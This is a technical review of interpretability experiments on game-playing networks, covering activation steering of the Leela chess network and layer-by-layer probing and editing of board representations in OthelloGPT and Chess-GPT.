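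The team averaged these values over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. The early and middle layers favor moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the layers favor such moves less and increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This shift happens while Leela's play improves by more than 1,000 points, so caution is probably useful in most positions. Puzzles are unusual because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The measure also covers only one move ahead, so it includes the immediate risk of a sacrifice but not the checkmate that follows.

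Leela is trained to predict the moves that a search examines most often. When the team ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. The team concludes that Leela rejects these sacrifices because of a habit that works in its usual training positions but fails in these puzzles. When Leela plays as a complete engine, search usually corrects the error, finding the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles after examining 8 positions and in 99.1% after 2,048.

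### Steering against caution

To test whether caution causes the reversals, Sandmann and colleagues added a vector to the residual stream at all 64 squares:

h′ = h + α · N · v.

Here N is the average length of the activations at that layer, and v is a direction of length 1. The researchers obtained v from gradients, which measure how a small change in the activations would alter the full network's preference for a concept. They averaged the gradients over all squares of 10,000 game positions and used no puzzles. The direction v is therefore based on the effect on Leela's moves, whereas a probe's direction is based on how well it predicts a fact.

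The researchers tried every concept at every layer with 12 strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. Choosing the best of so many settings and measuring it on the same puzzles would exaggerate the benefit, so they split 10,000 general puzzles in half, chose the strength for each concept and layer on one half, and measured the result on the other. They repeated this with 200 random splits. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, raising the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. When they chose the concept, layer and strength together, they arrived at this concept and layer in 180 of the 200 splits.

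They then fixed the strength at −0.5, the best value on all 10,000 puzzles. They removed 53 forgotten puzzles that also appeared in the general set and applied this strength to the rest, of which Leela solved 71.7%. On the general set, random vectors did much worse on average than the safety-related ones, even though their strengths were chosen in the same way.

With the edit, Leela solved 519 more puzzles in the general set but failed 129 that it had solved before, about 1.5% of its earlier solutions. The effect on ordinary games is unknown because the tournament had no steered player. The edit could do much more harm there, since aggressive moves are correct more often in puzzles than in normal positions.

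For the same reason, the recovery of 71.7% doesn't prove that the edit restores solutions Leela had already computed. The edit also solves 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. A vector that made Leela favor captures and checks would help with both kinds of puzzle. The team tested this by measuring how well each concept distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that distinguish them more clearly are moderately better for steering, but three of the four safety-related concepts work better than this relationship predicts. A more direct control would measure how often the steered network plays a tempting sacrifice in positions where it fails.

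Steering also works in early layers. With more weight on the vulnerability of the opponent's king at layer 2, Leela solves 92.1% of the general puzzles, but it fails 186 that it had solved before. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this edit recovers, the probability of the correct move hardly changes through the intermediate layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log-odds appears in the last layer, twelve layers after the edit. The residual stream evidently carries the vector's effect forward to the last layer, so an edit can succeed at a layer other than the one where the network uses the edited information.

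## Comparison with Othello networks

Researchers had already found that in 8-layer Othello networks, probes read the board best after layers 6 to 8, while edits to a single layer work best near the middle. The 8-layer Chess-GPT matches this pattern closely, and the 12-layer chess model matches it loosely. For the third move, Leela shows a gap of similar size between the layers, but the tests used to measure it were very different. For player skill, nobody has measured which single layer is best to edit.

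### Reading the board from OthelloGPT

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's existing discs, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's color. A filled square never becomes empty again, but its disc can change color many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT on the move lists of 20 million games in which both sides played random legal moves. It has 8 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes the network's architecture as identical to Chess-GPT's. OthelloGPT's top-ranked move is legal in 99.99% of positions.

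Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, so Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes with one hidden layer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then showed that linear probes succeed on the same network if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". Karvonen built on this finding by training separate chess probes for White's and Black's turns. Nanda and colleagues also used the logit lens to check whether the network's first choice of move would be legal if the computation stopped after each layer.

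| After layer (of 8) | Squares correct, nonlinear probe | Squares correct, linear probe | First choice legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 90.9% | 78.5% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 94.8% | 84.8% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 96.6% | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 99.0% | 95.1% |
| 6 | 98.2% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 95.4% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The layer numbers for the linear probe involve some interpretation. Nanda and colleagues label the columns 0 to 7 and define 0 as the input to the first layer. But they report that their probe can tell empty squares from filled ones in that input only 76.8% of the time, so it could not reach 90.9% there on the harder three-way task. Their figures also match, to within 0.1 percentage points, those for layers 1 to 8 in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023). The peak is therefore almost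 certainly after the seventh layer.

Accuracy also changes little across the layers near its peak. Hazineh and colleagues measured 99.5% after each of layers 6, 7 and 8. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained another 8-layer network on 5 million random games. Accuracy was highest at layer 6 and above 97% at every layer from 5 to 8.

### Edits that run through several layers

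To test whether OthelloGPT uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one disc in the network's activations and checked whether its moves fitted the new board. They adjusted the activations at the latest move by gradient descent,

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's error when the altered board counts as correct. They did this at a chosen starting layer and again at every later layer.

The repetition was necessary because the network partly undid the change. In one example, they flipped a disc after layer 5, and the probe showed the original color again after layer 6. When they repeated the edit at the following layers, the network stopped restoring the original color.

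The score compares the network's top N moves with the N moves that are legal on the altered board. Each illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. Without an edit, the average was 2.68 errors, or about 1.3 illegal moves per position. Edits from layer 4 to layer 8 reduced the average to 0.12, or one illegal move in about 17 positions. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

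Li and colleagues' main text gives layer 4 as the best layer at which to start edits, but two appendices give layer 5. They explain that edits starting earlier disturb layers that don't yet represent the board reliably, while edits starting very late leave too little computation for the network to adapt its moves.

Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector once at every layer instead of using gradient descent. Flipping a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. The network's predictions changed only if they edited enough layers.

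More recent studies have kept this design. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, edited every layer and brought the errors close to zero, even when they changed several discs at once. But they searched for the best edit strengths separately for each test position, so their result is an upper bound, like Karvonen's 98%. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, also edited all eight layers together and describe single-layer tests as still open.

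These experiments show that OthelloGPT uses its board representation, but they don't show which layer matters most. A best starting layer of 4 means that adding layer 3 or leaving out layer 4 makes the edit worse. Layer 6 could still contribute more than layer 4.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that editing only one layer also had some effect in Li and colleagues' experiment. But all of those edits continued through the last layer, so the one-layer edit must have been to the last layer alone, where an edit has the least chance of working. The same paper suggests that editing "horizontally" along a single layer, apparently meaning at every move so far, might work well. Karvonen's successful single-layer edits to Chess-GPT already do something similar, since they are applied at every character.

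### Edits to a single layer

Hazineh and colleagues ran the first layer-by-layer sweep of OthelloGPT. They took a position with two possible next moves, A and B, and let the network process B. They then edited its activations so that the probe's output matched the board that A would have produced. If the edit works, the network's scores for the following move should resemble its scores after A. They measured this resemblance by cosine similarity over 50 games.

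The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although probes read 99.5% of squares correctly there. Hazineh and colleagues plot the results but don't give the numbers, so the exact peak is uncertain.

The last layer is not very informative, because only the output head comes after it. The failure at layer 7 is more informative, and the logit lens suggests a reason for it. By that point the network's top-ranked move is already legal in 99.6% of positions, so layer 8 has very little left to compute. The attention heads also fit this explanation, since Hazineh and colleagues classify about 87% of the attention in layers 5 and 6 as following one player's moves, but only 22% in layer 7.

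They also edited a network with a single layer, and when this failed they concluded that shallow networks represent the board without using it. That doesn't follow, because the only layer is also the last, and an edit after the last layer would fail in almost any network. The results for a 4-layer network resembled those for 8 layers.

Baldwin replaced the whole board instead of one disc. The probe at a layer is a table of weights W that turns 512 activations into 192 scores, three for each of the 64 squares. Baldwin chose the scores s that a different game's board should produce and calculated

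x′ = W⁺ · s,

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, which gives the shortest vector that comes as close as possible to those scores. This vector then overwrote the residual stream. Over roughly 28,000 replacements, the network gave the least probability to illegal moves when Baldwin overwrote layer 4 or layer 5. After earlier replacements, the network mostly restored the board from the actual game.

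The decline after layer 5 is weaker evidence than it seems. The new vector depends on at most 192 directions, so the replacement deletes whatever the stream held in the other 320 or more, including any move scores the network has already computed outside the board directions. A late replacement could therefore fail because it destroys these scores, even if the remaining layers still use the board. The experiment does show that the layers after layer 4 or 5 can work out most of the legal moves from little more than a board.

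An experiment by Chawla and colleagues supports this reading. They trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a version identical except for scrambled square names, and found a single rotation that converts the activations for one version into those for the other. When they applied it after any one layer except the eighth, the network predicted almost perfectly in the other version. The rotation also converts any move scores already in the stream, and it still works at layers where Hazineh and colleagues' board edits have no effect. Late layers can therefore respond to a change that includes the moves as well as the board.

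The best layer for an edit also depends on which fact it changes. Baldwin trained probes to detect whose turn it is and found that switching the turn caused the fewest errors at layer 1. The network then rebuilt most of the board with the colors reversed. When the edit changes the board itself, the relevant later computation may be the check that a move traps discs. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites research by Singh and colleagues that found the neurons for this rule concentrated in layers 5 and 6. An edit after layer 4 or 5 would reach at least some of these neurons, whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1.

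### The networks side by side

The table below counts layers from 1 and gives each one as a percentage of the network's depth. For example, the best single layer for editing the 8-layer Chess-GPT is number 4 in Karvonen's code, which counts from 0. It is therefore the fifth layer, and its depth is

(4 + 1) / 8 = 62.5%,

which rounds to 63%. One layer is 12.5% of the depth of this network but only 6.7% of Leela's.

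| Network and information | Layers | Best-decoded layer | Most effective layer to edit or patch | Measure of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board, Li and colleagues | 8 | 7 (88%) | 4 (50%), as the start of a range ending at 8 | Errors in the list of legal moves |
| Othello board, Nanda and colleagues | 8 | 7 (88%) | Not measured by layer | Errors in the list of legal moves |
| Othello board, Hazineh and colleagues | 8 | 6–8 (75–100%) | Middle layers, with no effect at 7 and 8 | Similarity to the move scores for the intended board |
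| Othello board, Baldwin | 8 | 6 (75%) | 4–5 (50–63%) | Probability of illegal moves |
| Othello board, human games, Li and colleagues | 8 | 4 (50%) | Not measured | None |
| Chess board, Karvonen | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | Share of sampled moves that are legal |
| Chess board, Karvonen | 16 | 12 (75%) | Not measured by layer | Share of sampled moves that are legal |
| Chess board, Davis and colleagues | 12 | 7–8 (58–67%) | 3–7 (25–58%) | Legal move probability mass |
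| Player skill, Karvonen | 8 and 16 | Last (100%) | Not measured by layer | Win rate |
| Leela's third move, Jenner and colleagues | 15 | 12 (80%) | 10–11 (67–73%) | Log-odds reduction after patching |

The 8-layer Chess-GPT matches Baldwin's Othello network almost exactly. Both are easiest to read after layer 6, and single-layer edits work best after layer 5 in one and after layers 4 and 5 in the other. Chess-GPT is also closer to Li and colleagues' network than it appears in the table. Multi-layer edits work best across layers 5 to 8 in Karvonen's network and layers 4 (or 5) to 8 in theirs.

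The curves around these peaks differ more between the two games. After layer 4, linear probes recover 98.3% of an Othello board, but only about 80% of a chess board in Karvonen's short training run. Edits nevertheless work best at about the same depth in both games. Deleting a chess piece after layer 7 still achieves about a quarter of the greatest possible improvement, while Hazineh and colleagues found no effect at that layer in Othello.

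In the 12-layer chess model, the gap is in the same direction, but it could be anywhere from zero to five layers. Both of the model's ranges are also earlier in the network than Chess-GPT's. This row agrees with the Othello results but adds little precision.

For skill, the gap between the probe peak and the edit peak cannot be compared with Othello because no edit peak is available. The closest Othello experiment is Baldwin's, which used a network trained on games whose players preferred moves near one corner of the board. Probes identified the corner with up to 99% accuracy in the middle layers, whereas skill in Chess-GPT is easiest to read at the last layer. The two may not be equivalent, because a corner preference is visible in the arrangement of the discs. Probes could identify the corner with 93% accuracy even in a network trained on games without that preference. Editing one layer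 failed to change the preference, and editing several layers changed the network's first choice but never fully reversed the preference.

For Leela's third move, reading and patching are one or two layers apart, or 7% to 13% of the network's depth. This is close to the distances in Othello, but the gap could arise just because the probe reads two squares while the patch changes only one. OthelloGPT also has no equivalent to compare with, because it was trained on random games, where representing one particular future move would be of little use.

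### Obstacles to a direct comparison

Most Othello edits change the activations only at the latest move, while Karvonen's edits to Chess-GPT change them at every character and leave fewer unedited copies of the board. The two curves can therefore have a similar shape even though early edits fail for different reasons. In Othello, the network may have restored the original board from the unedited copies, while in Chess-GPT the probe's vector more likely didn't yet represent the piece.

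The edited facts also differ. Nanda and colleagues found that OthelloGPT distinguishes filled squares from empty ones with 98.9% accuracy after the attention step of the first layer. This only requires checking whether a square appears in the list of moves. Computing a disc's color takes more layers because the color depends on every flip since the disc was placed. In chess, even the presence of a piece depends on a chain of earlier moves and captures, so deleting a chess piece may be computationally closer to flipping an Othello disc than to erasing one. No published sweep erases discs one layer at a time, so we can't check whether this difference changes the best layer to edit.

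OthelloGPT and Chess-GPT also learned different tasks. In OthelloGPT's training games, players choose at random among the legal moves, so the network only has to find those moves and give them equal probability. A network trained on human chess must also predict which legal move a person would choose. It might have to work out the legal moves in earlier layers to leave room for this, or it might do both at once. The board edits in both games all measure legality, so they don't show where the network uses the board to choose between legal moves. The tests on Leela measure the choice of a good move, which is another reason not to treat Leela's gap as the same phenomenon.

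Averages over whole games hide differences between early and late positions. In the second half of an Othello game, OthelloGPT often gets all the legal moves right before the layer where probes first read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses simpler rules when few squares are left. Consistent with this, Hazineh and colleagues found that single-layer edits work less well late in the game. But edits to every layer cut the errors in late positions from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still uses its board representation. The best layer to edit may change as the game goes on, but no study of either game reports the layer sweep separately for early and late positions in enough detail to tell.

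A late probe edit may fail because its vector is wrong, but this can't explain a failed patch, since a patch copies activations that the network produced itself. Baldwin's replacement is between the two because it overwrites the whole stream, but with a vector calculated from a probe. A closer equivalent to the Leela experiment would copy the full activations between two Othello games that differ by one disc, one layer at a time. In a transcript network, this would replace the whole board and the move scores together, since the squares don't have separate activations.

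### Human games and random games

Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their methods on an Othello network trained on human games. Their paper covers only the network trained on random games, so it gives no figures for these results. Li and colleagues give probe results for a network trained on human games from online Othello archives. Its board is much harder to read than that of the network trained on random games. The best nonlinear probe gets 90.6% of squares right, after layer 4, and accuracy falls to 87.6% by the last layer. The network's first choice is illegal in 5.17% of positions, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on random games.

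Li and colleagues edited this network's representation of each square in turn, from layer 4 onward, and recorded how much the probability of its chosen move fell. Editing the squares that make the move legal usually had a large effect, but so did editing many others. They attribute the effect of these other squares to strategy, since a strong move depends on more of the board than a legal one does. They didn't measure how often the edited network's moves fitted the altered board.

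Karvonen suspected that the dataset of human Othello games was too small, and trained Chess-GPT on 16 million games, by his count 120 times as many. The successful edits to Chess-GPT show that a network trained on human games can form a board representation that researchers can edit. But Karvonen changed the game as well as the number of examples, so the edits don't show that size was the problem in Othello.

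The difference in size is even larger in tokens. Li and colleagues trained on 80% of about 140,000 human games, which is under 7 million tokens at no more than 60 moves per game. Chess-GPT's training set has 6.5 billion characters, almost a thousand times as much text.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained several kinds of network on different numbers of Othello games. The table below gives the share of illegal moves for GPT-2. These rates are much higher than those Li and colleagues reported, perhaps because some of the tests require two moves in a row.

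| Training games | Human games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 78.5% | 76.3% |
| 20,000 | 34.7% | 70.8% |
| 200,000 | Not available | 43.6% |
| 2 million | Not available | 29.0% |
| Full dataset | 28.1% | 5.2% |

The full human dataset has about 120,000 training games, and the full random dataset has roughly 20 million. A network trained on 200,000 random games makes more illegal moves than one trained on all the human games. Random games are therefore no better than human games when the datasets are similarly small, which supports size as an explanation for the difference between networks trained on the full datasets.

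When trained on 20,000 games, however, GPT-2 makes far fewer illegal moves if the games are human rather than random, and so do Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. Each network is tested on the kind of games it was trained on. Human games are more repetitive, so a network can often find a legal move by continuing a familiar sequence, and training on them puts less pressure on it to represent the board accurately. The networks trained on human games also improve slowly with more data. GPT-2's error rate falls by less than seven percentage points between 20,000 games and the full dataset.

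Cao and colleagues cite further evidence from Vafa and colleagues. An Othello network trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games if experimenters replace a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games doesn't have this problem. A network trained on championship games may be relying on familiar sequences, in which case editing its board representation would have less effect on its moves. This reliance could result from too few training games, too little variety in them, or both.

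Dataset size probably explains much of the poor results, but the existing comparisons change the kind of game, its variety and the number of examples at the same time. The cleanest test would be to train OthelloGPT on about 112,000 random games, the number Li and colleagues had for the version trained on human games, and repeat the edits. If the edits also failed, the small dataset would be enough to explain the poor results, but if they worked, the cause would have to be how people play. Training a second network on 112,000 of Karvonen's chess games would show whether the same limit applies in chess.
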